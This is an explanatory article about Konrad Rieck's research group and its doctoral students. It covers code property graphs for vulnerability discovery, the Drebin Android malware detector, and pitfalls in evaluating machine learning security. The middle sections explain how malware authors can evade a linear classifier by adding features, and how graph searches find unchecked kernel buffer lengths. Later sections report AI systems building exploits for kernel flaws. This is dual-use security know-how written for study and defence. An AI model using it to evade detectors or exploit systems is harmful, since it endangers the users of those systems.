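# Konrad Rieck's doctoral students and their influence on machine learning security research

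## Rieck's research group and the people trained in it

Konrad Rieck is a German computer scientist who works on computer security and machine learning. He took his doctorate at TU Berlin in 2009 with a thesis on intrusion detection (spotting attacks in network traffic). His homepage, *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*, lists his earlier employers as the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST, the University of Göttingen and TU Braunschweig. According to *Welcome Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* (2023), published by the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), he returned to TU Berlin on 1 January 2023 to fill a new chair called Machine Learning and Security, which is also the name of his research group. The chair belongs to BIFOLD, the university's AI institute, where Rieck is deputy director.

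Much of the group's work over the past fifteen years came from six people who wrote their doctoral theses under Rieck: Fabian Yamaguchi, Christian Wressnegger, Hugo Gascon, Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and Alexander Warnecke. Their subjects range from searching source code for security holes to removing data from a model already trained on it.

Machine Learning and Security's *Welcome and Overview* describes two lines of research in the group. The group builds programs that learn to protect computers and to find security problems automatically. It also studies how attackers can fool or spy on programs that learn, and what to do about it. The two lines are closely connected, because once people rely on a malware detector that learns, it becomes a target for malware writers, who stand to lose money if it detects their work.

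Rieck's papers from before 2011, as listed in Machine Learning and Security's *Publications*, are mostly about detecting attacks and malware, along with the mathematics of comparing strings and other structured data. The earliest title on the list that plainly concerns an attack on a learning method is a 2014 paper on "poisoning", or feeding misleading data to, a program that groups malware by behaviour. By 2026 such attacks make up a large part of the list, with papers on steering autonomous vehicles with manipulated image patches and on identifying the system that runs a language model.

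Rieck holds a European Research Council grant for MALFOY ("Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security"), a project that uses machine learning as a tool for attack. According to BIFOLD, a learning algorithm makes suggestions to tools that search for vulnerabilities and learns from their feedback. The team also designs defenses against the attacks it invents.

### From an app to a list of numbers

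Preprocessing covers all the steps that turn a real object into the numbers a model receives. An Android app, for example, is a bundle of code, pictures and settings, which most learning methods cannot use directly. Another program therefore unpacks the app, checks it for a fixed set of properties, and writes 1 for each property it finds and 0 for each it doesn't. The properties might be permission to send text messages, permission to read the address book, permission to use the camera, and code from a known advertising company. A wallpaper app that secretly sends text messages to an expensive number owned by its author, and has only the first two properties, would become (1, 1, 0, 0).

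The list of numbers is a vector, a point in the feature space, which has one dimension per property. The apps themselves, which a phone can install and run, make up the problem space.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. In this case the examples are apps that analysts have already marked as malicious or harmless. A very simple classifier learns one weight per property from them and then computes a score for each new app:

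score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here the x's are the app's four numbers and the w's are the weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the classifier labels the app as malware. A property with a negative weight counts as a sign that the app is harmless. Suppose training has produced the weights 2, 1, −1 and −0.5 and a threshold of 2.5. The wallpaper app scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the classifier flags it. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more complicated function, but its input is still only the numbers that preprocessing has produced.

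Now the author wants to get past the classifier. In the feature space, changing the third number from 0 to 1 is enough, because it lowers the score to 2, which is below the threshold. But the author has to produce a real app that has this vector and still sends its messages. The camera change is easy, since an app can request a permission it never uses. Changing the first number from 1 to 0 would lower the score further, to 1, but then the app could no longer send the texts that earn the money. Adding the advertising code might require further permissions, so one change to the app could alter several numbers.

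Quiring's thesis, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021), is about this gap. Quiring argues that most earlier research looked at attacks only in the feature space, although in most applications feature vectors and real objects do not correspond one to one. Two different apps can share a vector, and some vectors may belong to no working app. An attacker who has found a promising vector x′ still needs a real object z′ with φ(z′) = x′, where φ is the preprocessing. There is no general way to invert φ, so an attack that works on vectors may be useless in practice.

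Attackers can also target preprocessing. If it reads only the files that come with the app, malicious code that the app downloads later leaves no trace in the vector, and no choice of weights will let the model detect it. Quiring studied this kind of weakness in programs that shrink images before they reach a model. Attacks on these programs do not depend on the model or its training data.

### The six doctoral students

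The six degrees come from three universities because the group moved. Braunschweig awarded four of them, and Warnecke, who was still writing his thesis when Rieck left for Berlin, received his from TU Berlin. The table gives the year of each person's first joint paper with Rieck, which is easier to establish than the start date of their contract.

| Name | With Rieck | Thesis | Degree | Latest post on record |
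|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabian Yamaguchi | Göttingen; joint papers from 2011 | *Pattern-Based Vulnerability Discovery* (2015) | University of Göttingen | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Whirly Labs; adjunct professor, Stellenbosch University |
| Christian Wressnegger | Berlin, Göttingen, Braunschweig; joint papers from 2012 | *Efficient Machine Learning for Attack Detection* (2018) | TU Braunschweig | Professor, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology |
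| Hugo Gascon | Berlin, Göttingen, Braunschweig; joint papers from 2012 | *Defending Against Targeted Attacks with Pattern Recognition* (2019) | TU Braunschweig | GEC and Comillas Pontifical University (as of 2025) |
| Daniel Arp | Göttingen, Braunschweig, later Berlin; joint papers from 2013 | *Efficient and Explainable Detection of Mobile Malware with Machine Learning* (2019) | TU Braunschweig | Assistant professor, TU Wien |
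| Erwin Quiring | Braunschweig; joint papers from 2016 | *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021) | TU Braunschweig | Ruhr University Bochum (as of 2025) |
| Alexander Warnecke | Braunschweig, Berlin; joint papers from 2019 | *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) | TU Berlin | AI security engineer, Databricks |

Before his doctorate, Yamaguchi worked in security. According to his homepage, *Dr. Fabian Yamaguchi*, he looked for vulnerabilities at the company Recurity Labs from 2006 to 2011, then did a master's degree at TU Berlin and moved to Göttingen, where he was a research assistant and later a postdoc under Rieck. The alumni list in Machine Learning and Security's *Research Team* still places him at ShiftLeft, the company built on the code property graph from his thesis, but this is out of date. By 2023, his speaker biography for BSides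 Cape Town, a South African security conference, gave his ShiftLeft title as chief scientist emeritus and his main job as Whirly Labs, a security firm he co-founded after moving to Cape Town. Stackforce's *Fabian Yamaguchi*, a profile on a talent site, lists the same posts. ShiftLeft has since changed its name to Qwiet AI, and the software company Harness has acquired it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

In the acknowledgements of *Efficient Machine Learning for Attack Detection* (2018), Christian Wressnegger recalls contacting Rieck out of the blue, without funding, to ask about an internship. Rieck told him to apply for a doctoral position at the next call, a few months later. He started in Berlin, where Rieck and Klaus-Robert Müller, a machine learning professor at TU Berlin, supervised him. According to his own page, *Prof. Dr. Christian Wressnegger*, he now heads the research group "Artificial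 Intelligence and Security" in Karlsruhe and co-directs the KASTEL Security Research Labs, one of Germany's three competence centres for cybersecurity. He has also been a junior fellow at Rieck's institute, BIFOLD, since November 2025, according to its page *Prof. Dr. Christian Wressnegger*.

Gascon took the least direct path of the six. According to his old staff page at TU Braunschweig, he studied telecommunication engineering at Carlos III University of Madrid and then joined Müller's machine learning group in Berlin. He published as Hugo Gascon, but his thesis, *Defending Against Targeted Attacks with Pattern Recognition* (Gascón Polanco, 2019), has his full name on the title page. In it he thanks colleagues in Berlin, Göttingen and Braunschweig, and two teams at the American security company Symantec, where he took what he calls a detour. The thesis is about defending against attacks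 aimed at a chosen victim, from detection through analysis to response. He defended it on 2 April 2019. By the following year he was a senior data scientist at DCSO, the German Cybersecurity Organization, in a team that applied machine learning to threat detection, according to the speakers' list of AMLD, a machine learning conference at the Swiss university EPFL. The only record of what came next is the alumni list of Machine Learning and Security, which gives him the title of professor and two affiliations, Comillas Pontifical University and an organisation listed only as "GEC".

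After a diploma at TU Berlin and a doctorate at Braunschweig, Arp left Rieck's group and became a postdoc in TU Berlin's machine learning department, and he visited University College London and King's College London from September 2022 to July 2023, according to TU Berlin's *Dr. Daniel Arp*. He rejoined Rieck's group in November 2023, according to Machine Learning and Security's *News and Updates*, and has since moved to Vienna. TU Wien's *Daniel Christopher Arp* lists him as teaching courses on explainable AI and on machine learning for computer security in the winter of 2026.

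Before his first paper with Rieck, Quiring had studied in Münster, written his master's thesis in Binghamton under Matthias Kirchner, and published on digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify an image. A chapter of his doctoral thesis links watermarking to machine learning, so at least this part of the group's work has roots outside it. *Erwin Quiring*, from Ruhr University Bochum's computer security research cluster CASA, lists him at the university in a research hub on secure systems that ran from 2019 to 2025.

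Rieck's influence is easier to see in Warnecke's case. Warnecke took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Göttingen, according to BIFOLD's *Dr. Alexander Warnecke*. In his thesis, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024), which he defended on 16 April 2024, he thanks Rieck for awakening his interest in machine learning at Göttingen and Wressnegger for teaching him how academia works. According to Databricks' *Alex Warnecke*, he is now an AI security engineer at the company, which sells software for handling data.

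The six learned from one another as well as from Rieck, as Wressnegger's part in Warnecke's training shows. They also wrote papers together, so it is often hard to credit a method to one of them alone. Gascon, Wressnegger, Yamaguchi and Arp all co-wrote a 2015 paper on Pulsar, a tool that tests network programs by sending them malformed messages. Arp, Quiring, Warnecke and Wressnegger all co-wrote the group's 2022 paper on common mistakes in security research that uses machine learning.

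Rieck won the German CAST/GI dissertation award for IT security in 2010, Yamaguchi won it in 2016, and Wressnegger was a runner-up in 2019. These results are some outside evidence that the theses were good, but the prize is national and doesn't measure what later researchers did with the work.

### Other alumni

The Machine Learning and Security group lists four more past members with doctorates, all in industry: Tom Ganz at Amazon, Ansgar Kellner at Volkswagen, Marius Musch at 1&1 Telecommunication and Guido Schwenk at the energy company Vattenfall. The list was wrong about Yamaguchi, so these posts may also be out of date. Ganz was clearly a doctoral student of the group and defended a thesis on locating software defects in April 2024, ten days after Warnecke. Schwenk's case is less clear, because the title page of his 2019 thesis, *Features and Machine Learning Systems for Structured and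 Sequential Data*, lists Müller as the first examiner and Rieck as the second. The group's publication list contains no thesis by Kellner or Musch, so it is safer to call them group members. Thorsten Eisenhofer, a co-author of many of the group's recent papers, is also better described as a group member, because he already had his doctorate when he joined as a postdoc in September 2023.

Of the ten past members with doctorates, Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger work at universities, while Ganz, Kellner, Musch, Schwenk and Warnecke work at companies. Yamaguchi works at a company and also holds a university post, and Gascon seems to do the same. Everyone with an academic career is among the six. So far, only Wressnegger and Arp are known to hold full-time professorships, which allow them to train their own doctoral students.

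## Finding software vulnerabilities with code property graphs: Yamaguchi, from 2011

Yamaguchi's thesis, *Pattern-Based Vulnerability Discovery* (2015), is about helping people find security holes in code faster. He points out that experts who read code by hand still found most critical vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, a missing check in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of a large share of the web's encrypted sites in 2014. Academic researchers mostly tried to automate the whole search with exact, proof-like methods, which were hard to apply to large programs. Yamaguchi considered full automation "possibly hopeless" and wanted a program that picks out the few places in a large codebase that are worth an auditor's time.

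Yamaguchi built three learning methods for finding vulnerabilities, none of which needs labelled examples of vulnerable code. Many flaws depend on the details of one program, and an outside auditor has no time to collect examples of them.

- **Finding code similar to a known flaw (2011 and 2012).** The method ranks a program's functions (its named blocks of code) by how closely they resemble a function with a known flaw. In tests, it reduced the functions an auditor had to inspect to 8.7% on average. Yamaguchi wrote the first paper with Rieck and Felix Lindner, who had given him his first job in the field.
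- **Spotting missing checks (2013).** Chucky, which he built with Wressnegger, Gascon and Rieck, compares functions that handle similar data and flags any that leave out a check the others make.
- **Inferring search patterns (2015).** This method groups the calls to a risky function by where their inputs come from, learns which checks are usual in each group, and writes a search query for calls that lack them. Yamaguchi, Maier and colleagues, in *Automatic Inference of Search Patterns for Taint-Style Vulnerabilities*, tested it on known flaws in five projects. It cut the code to review by 94.9% and led them to 8 new vulnerabilities. Gascon was one of the co-authors.

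The third method's queries run on a code property graph, a data structure Yamaguchi had introduced a year earlier. The code property graph became his best-known work.

### Three graphs of one function

In *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (2014), Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues explain the graph with a small C function. The letters labeling its four statements are added here.

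```c
void foo() {
    int x = source();     // A
    if (x < MAX) {        // B
        int y = 2 * x;    // C
        sink(y);          // D
    }
}
```

The function fetches a number x. If x is below a limit, the function doubles it and passes the result on. Compiler designers had long used three kinds of graph to describe such code.

The abstract syntax tree records how the code is nested. In statement C, for example, the assignment has two branches, y and a multiplication, and the multiplication branches into 2 and x. The tree contains every detail of the code, but it doesn't show the order in which statements run or where a value ends up.

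The control flow graph has one node per statement or condition, and its edges give the possible orders of execution. The program dependence graph has the same nodes but different edges. A data edge means that one statement uses a value that another has produced, and a control edge means that a condition decides whether a statement runs. For foo, the edges are:

| From | To | Control flow | Dependence |
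|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | next step | data (x) |
| A | C | none | data (x) |
| B | C | if true | control |
| B | D | none | control |
| B | end of function | if false | none |
| C | D | next step | data (y) |
| D | end of function | next step | none |

All three graphs have a node for each statement and each condition, so they can be merged. The merged graph is the syntax tree with the edges of the other two graphs added between its nodes for A, B, C and D. A search can then move from one kind of information to another at any statement.

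Formally, the result is a property graph G = (V, E, λ, μ). V is a set of nodes and E a set of directed edges. The function λ gives each edge a label, such as "control flow", and μ attaches further properties to nodes and edges, such as the name of a variable. Two nodes may have several edges between them, as A and B do here. With the subscripts A, C and P for the syntax tree, the control flow graph and the program dependence graph, a code property graph has

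V = V_A

E = E_A ∪ E_C ∪ E_P

λ = λ_A ∪ λ_C ∪ λ_P

μ = μ_A ∪ μ_P

All the nodes come from the syntax tree, because the other two graphs add only edges. The control flow graph needs no properties beyond its edge labels, so there is no μ_C.

### A search for unchecked lengths

A traversal is a query on this graph. It takes one set of nodes and returns another, so analysts can chain simple traversals into complicated ones. Formally, it is a function T: P(V) → P(V), where V is the graph's set of nodes and P(V) is the set of all subsets of V.

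A common flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is copying data using a length that an attacker controls. The kernel function get_user fetches a value from an ordinary program, which an attacker may have written. The C function memcpy copies a block of memory, and its third argument is the number of bytes to copy. If the kernel passes the fetched value as that argument without checking it, an attacker can supply 200 when the destination has room for 64 bytes, and memcpy overwrites the 136 bytes that follow. An attacker can sometimes use such a buffer overflow to take control of the machine.

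In slightly simplified notation, a first attempt at a search is

MATCH(get_user) ∘ SOURCES ∘ ARG₃(memcpy)

The chain runs from right to left. ARG₃(memcpy) uses the syntax tree to collect the third argument of every call to memcpy. SOURCES moves from each argument to the statement that contains it, then follows the data edges back to the statements that produced its variables. MATCH keeps the statements that call get_user.

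This search also returns harmless code in which the programmer has checked the length. A better version is

ARG₁(get_user) ∘ UNSANITIZED(T) ∘ ARG₃(memcpy)

Here T describes a check, such as a comparison involving the length. UNSANITIZED follows the data edges as before, but it returns a source only if the control flow graph has a path from there to memcpy that passes no such check and never reassigns the variable. If the programmer compares the length with the buffer size before copying, every path passes the check and the search returns nothing, but it reports the code if the comparison comes only after the copy.

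When Yamaguchi and colleagues searched the kernel, they counted any comparison involving the length as a check, even an incorrect one. This reduces false alarms but misses vulnerabilities where the check is faulty.

Other researchers had already merged program graphs in the 1990s, and several teams had designed query languages for finding bugs. By the team's own account, earlier work on merged graphs lacked the idea of describing vulnerabilities as graph traversals.

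### The Linux kernel test

The team first examined how many kinds of flaw a traversal can describe. They sorted the 88 vulnerabilities recorded for the Linux kernel in 2012 into 12 types by cause, then worked out which graphs a traversal needs to describe each type.

| Graphs required | Types (number of vulnerabilities in 2012) |
|---|---|
| Syntax tree alone | Insecure arguments (1) |
| Syntax tree and dependence graph | Missing permission checks (6), division by zero (3), some buffer overflows |
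| Syntax tree and control flow graph | Resource leaks (10), some uses of memory after its release (3 in all) |
| All three | Memory disclosure (21), buffer overflows in general (16), null pointer dereference (8), integer overflows (3), integer type errors (1) |
| No combination suffices | Design errors (10), race conditions (6) |

Traversals can't describe design errors because the code doesn't record what its designer intended. Race conditions depend on the timing of concurrent processes, which can only be observed when the program runs. These two types account for 16 of the 88 vulnerabilities, so the team's statement that traversals can describe "almost all" of them is generous. The statement is also a judgement about what traversals could express, since the team did not write one for every type.

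In the second half of the test, the team searched kernel version 3.10-rc1 for unknown vulnerabilities. Its graph had 52 million nodes and 87 million edges, and a laptop needed 110 minutes to load it into a database. The team then ran four traversals, which took less than 40 seconds, and found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities: seven buffer overflows, two memory disclosures, five errors in giving programs access to physical memory, and four cases where an attacker could make the kernel request zero bytes of memory. The kernel's developers had fixed 17 of them by the time of the paper and were working on the last.

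The buffer overflow search returned only 11 functions, seven of which were vulnerable, so an auditor would have had few false alarms to check. The paper doesn't give these figures for the other three searches. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were in drivers, the code that operates individual devices, and five of those drivers were in the "staging" directory, where Linux keeps drivers that don't yet meet its standards. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the most carefully reviewed parts of the kernel.

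Yamaguchi and colleagues list several limits of their method. It examines code without running it, and it cannot detect when two differently written expressions are equivalent. A match is only a possible vulnerability, which a person has to confirm, because no program can find every vulnerability in every other program without error. The traversals also stayed within single functions, although data often passes through several.

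The 2015 work on search patterns extended the graph across function boundaries and partly automated the writing of traversals. For the 738 calls to memcpy in OpenSSL, the method generated 38 queries, only one of which concerned lengths that came straight from the network. According to Yamaguchi, that query returned seven calls, including the two instances of the Heartbleed vulnerability. But the method learns what a normal check looks like from other calls in the same program, so it needs enough of them. It failed to infer any check in the PDF library Poppler, which had only 22 calls to the function in question.

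### From Joern to Harness

The team's software became Joern, an open-source tool that researchers still use to extract code property graphs. ShiftLeft, later renamed Qwiet AI, built a commercial product on the same idea. The group kept in touch with the company and in 2023 presented joint work with it on inferring data types in JavaScript, according to Machine Learning and Security.

In May 2024 the 2014 paper won the Test-of-Time Award of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where it first appeared. Qwiet AI (2024) congratulated the four authors and said its product was built on the graph. The company has also promoted combining the graph with language models to find and patch flaws.

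Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software, bought Qwiet AI, effective 26 September 2025. Nagaraj (2025), in *Harness strengthens application security with Qwiet AI acquisition*, names Yamaguchi as the creator of the graph and as Harness's Principal Code Security Scientist, a more recent post than those in his older profiles. Qwiet AI's product uses the graph to identify which flaws an attacker's input can reach, much as the memcpy search does. Harness (2025) advertises a "97% true positive rate" but doesn't describe the test behind it. The purchase is good evidence that the idea has commercial value, but it doesn't show how well the product works.

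Devign and ReVeal, two well-known detectors built by outside researchers, replace the auditor's handwritten graph traversals with a graph neural network. The network gives each node a list of numbers, repeatedly updates it using the numbers of neighbouring nodes, and then classifies the whole function as vulnerable or harmless. Unlike Yamaguchi's methods, these detectors need thousands of labelled functions to learn from.

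### Language models against line counts

Rieck's own group later tested these detectors and the language models that had overtaken them. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) compared both with a much simpler approach based on code metrics in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, which they presented at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, in April 2026.

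Code metrics are measurements of a program's text, such as the number of loops, local variables or "goto" statements. The team computed 23 of them for each function and trained an ordinary classifier on these numbers. They used PrimeVul, a benchmark of 224,533 C and C++ functions from 755 projects, with 6,062 vulnerable functions. The training functions are older than the test functions, as they would be in practice.

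The team trained five language models for code on the same data. They also prompted two general models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to reason step by step about a sample of 2,000 functions, without training them for the task. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions caught, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Method | Trained on PrimeVul | F1 score |
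|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | yes | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | yes | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | yes | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | yes | 18.6% |
| LineVul | yes | 18.5% |
| Better of Devign and ReVeal | yes | 17.8% |
| StarCoder 2 | yes | 17.1% |
| Better of two rule-based scanners | no | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | no | 4.4% |

The best language model did not perform statistically significantly better than the metrics classifier, although it has about 18 times as many parameters. A classifier given only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the metrics classifier's score. The graphs, which the team extracted with Joern, didn't help either. This counts against neural networks that learn from code graphs, but it has little bearing on Yamaguchi's traversals, because a person supplies the pattern for those.

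To find out why the scores were so close, the team examined how the five trained models make their predictions. They could recover most of the metrics from the models' internal values, and adding the metrics as an extra input improved the F1 score by less than 0.14 percentage points. They then compared earlier and later versions of the same functions from the projects' histories, and found that changes in the metrics explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's output, 38% in PDBERT's and 25% in LineVul's.

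The figure was close to zero for the two largest of the five models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these two rely on other simple features, since a deeper analysis should have given them better scores. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Only the three smaller models showed evidence of depending on the metrics.

The benchmark also lowers scores because it presents one function at a time, and the team acknowledges that many flaws are impossible to recognise without the surrounding program.

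### What newer models can find

GPT-4o was the newest model in the comparison, and later models soon outperformed it. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024) found that o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o at producing inputs that expose flaws in a modified version of the web server Nginx. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel. His article *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* reports that the model had no other tools. Yamaguchi's papers had cited a 2011 article by Heelan that urged researchers to "think cyborg, not robot".

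By 2026, AI models were doing the tasks Yamaguchi had built his methods for. Engineers working with OpenAI used them to set up a reusable search for variants of known vulnerabilities, which was also the aim of his 2011 paper. According to *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs*, the security company Netskope found that a version of GPT-5.5 was good at following attacker-controlled data from ordinary programs into the kernel, the same kind of path that the get_user search looks for.

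The largest result came on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in a single run and wrote patches for them. Each would let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The system had identified 1,724 flaws in total and built working attacks for the 948, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that not all of the flaws were new, because people were already discussing a third of them in public.

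The 18 flaws from 2014 are not directly comparable with OpenAI's results, because Yamaguchi's team searched for four patterns on a laptop, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a much broader search. Still, OpenAI's system works without an auditor to guide it, which Yamaguchi had thought might be impossible.

The main conclusion of the code metrics paper therefore doesn't hold for the newest models. A program that only counts loops and variables cannot build a working attack on the kernel. The paper's scores remain valid for the models it tested, but its doubts about larger models now look mistaken, and OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. The practical advice from Weissberg and colleagues, to look beyond single functions and divide the search into steps, has held up better. OpenAI's system divides the search between agents that look for suspicious code and agents that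 analyse it. Separate stages then confirm each flaw, test whether an attacker could exploit it, and write the patch.

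## Detecting malware and testing the detectors: Arp, Gascon and Wressnegger, from 2013

Yamaguchi's methods find mistakes in ordinary software. From 2013 the group also worked on detecting malicious Android apps. It later used Drebin, one of its detectors, as an example in its critique of how researchers test such detectors.

### Drebin

*DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) was designed to check apps for malware on the phone itself. Running each app and watching it would be too slow, so Drebin only reads the app's files. It takes four kinds of feature from the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs. These are the hardware and the permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system events it listens for. Four more come from the code: calls that Android restricts, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that are common in malware,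 and network addresses.

The vector is built like the wallpaper app's but has about 545,000 dimensions, one for each distinct string in the data. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, trained to separate malicious from harmless apps with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. An app's score is again the sum of its features' weights, so the phone only has to look up and add a short list of numbers. Analyzing an app took 10 seconds on average on the test phones.

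Drebin also uses the weights to explain its verdict to the user, by picking out the features that raised the score most and turning them into sentences. For FakeInstaller, a family of malware that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the largest average contributions came from a call that sends messages (1.12), the permission to send them (0.84) and the use of telephone hardware (0.57). These reasons are sensible, and because the score is a sum of weights, they also reflect how Drebin reached its verdict.

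Gascon had led a different approach a year earlier in *Structural Detection of Android Malware Using Embedded Call Graphs*, written with Yamaguchi, Arp and Rieck. The detector compares apps by the structure of their call graphs, which have a node for each function and an edge wherever one function calls another. Renaming a component doesn't change the graph's structure, whereas Arp and colleagues concede that it can weaken Drebin's features. But a phone's owner can understand "permission to send text messages" more easily than a pattern of function calls.

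The team tested Drebin on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps from August 2010 to October 2012. An app counted as malicious if at least two of ten virus scanners flagged it. The team trained Drebin on a random two thirds of the apps, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Drebin caught 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless apps. Three earlier methods caught between 10% and 50% at the same false-positive rate.

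Drebin also caught more malware than nine of the ten virus scanners. The comparison slightly favors Drebin because it had a higher false-positive rate than the scanners, none of which wrongly flagged more than 0.3% of the harmless apps. Drebin was poor at spotting a malware family that was missing from its training data, but adding ten examples of the family was usually enough to fix this.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means

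Suppose a detector with Drebin's rates checks 100,000 apps, of which 1% are malicious. It catches 940 of the 1,000 malicious apps and wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 1%. Only 49% of its 1,930 alarms are correct.

In general, if p is the share of malicious apps, d the detection rate and a the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

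In Drebin's own data, 4.3% of the apps were malicious, which gives a precision of 81%. With 10% malware, it would be 91%. The detector is the same in each case, so a researcher can make it look better by adding malware to the test set.

Arp and colleagues argued that a 1% false-alarm rate was acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so its owner could expect less than one false alarm. This is a fair argument for a phone, but the team also recommended Drebin for scanning app markets, where a desktop computer could check 100,000 apps in under a day. That scan would produce about a thousand false alarms to sort through every day.

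### Ten pitfalls

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common mistakes, including ignoring how rare attacks are. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Three of the eight authors, Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro, came from outside the group.

| Stage of work | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
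|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sampling bias | The data don't resemble what the system will meet in use |
| Collecting data | Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change later |
| Design and learning | Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice |
| Design and learning | Spurious correlations | The model picks up quirks of the data that have nothing to do with security |
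| Design and learning | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Researchers leave out simpler methods that might do as well |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in practice |
| Evaluation | Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore the rarity of attacks when they interpret a score |
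| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system under realistic conditions |
| Deployment | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning method itself |

To find out how common these pitfalls are, the team went through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked 30 that rely heavily on machine learning, on topics ranging from malware to game bots. Two reviewers rated each paper for each pitfall, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. If the reviewers were still unsure, they chose the milder rating. Their independent ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement).

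All 30 papers had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. Poor threat models, lab-only evaluations and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. The least common pitfall appeared in 17%. Papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. The team chose the papers by hand, so the percentages describe this sample and not the whole field.

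The team also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied. They agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average, and all accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own work.

The study's Android experiment shows how much a single pitfall can matter. AndroZoo, a public collection that then held over 11 million apps, draws on Google Play and many other markets. Apps picked from it at random come mostly from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A careless researcher therefore ends up with harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

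The team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless Google Play apps. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one, and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. With Drebin's features, a linear classifier caught 96.4% of the malware in the mixed dataset but only 84.6% when every app came from Google Play. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the problem. The classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, and one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com.

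The team ran three more experiments in other areas. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in code, caught 81.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while a linear classifier with about an eighteenth as many parameters caught 96.3%. The group's later comparison of language models with code metrics had a similar outcome. In the second experiment, a simple threshold on the number of network packets beat a neural intrusion detector on the detector's own test data. In the third, two programs that identify the author of a piece of code lost 48% of their accuracy after the team deleted unused template code from the test files.

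Arp, Quiring, Wressnegger and Eisenhofer have since worked with eleven others on a similar study of research on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (2026) identifies nine pitfalls and checks 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for them. According to the abstract on TU Wien's site, every paper has at least one pitfall, and the papers discuss only 15.7% of those present. There is little sign that researchers have become more open about pitfalls since the earlier study. The two studies cover different pitfalls, so the results don't show that researchers have become more careless.

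### Drebin by its authors' later standards

Drebin is one of the 30 papers, so it must have at least three of the ten pitfalls. Arp and colleagues report totals rather than results for each paper, but they say Drebin's dataset has the same kind of market bias as AndroZoo.

The 2014 paper has other problems. The team split the data randomly, so Drebin could be trained on apps from late 2012 and then tested on malware from 2010, which is a form of data snooping. The labels came from virus scanners, so malware that no scanner recognised counted as harmless. The team also removed adware from the data because it was hard to classify, although a real detector would have to deal with it. They acknowledged as a limitation that attackers could disguise malware with harmless features, but did not test Drebin against such attacks.

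The 94% therefore applies to malware that scanners already knew, from a period covered by Drebin's training data, and is little evidence of how well Drebin would detect next year's malware. The team had warned in 2014 that Drebin would need representative data and frequent retraining. In the later study, they write that all 30 papers made valuable contributions and that they don't mean to blame anyone, which is easier to believe because they included their own work.

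### Drift and the TESSERACT rules

Malware changes as its authors react to detectors, and harmless apps change too. This concept drift makes a trained model less accurate over time, but randomly splitting apps into training and test sets hides the loss of accuracy. *TESSERACT* (2018), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi, Cavallaro and two others, proposed three rules for a fairer test. All training apps must be older than the test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same periods, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which the team put at about 10% for Android. Arp co-authored the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), which reports that even regular retraining may not keep a classifier's performance steady.

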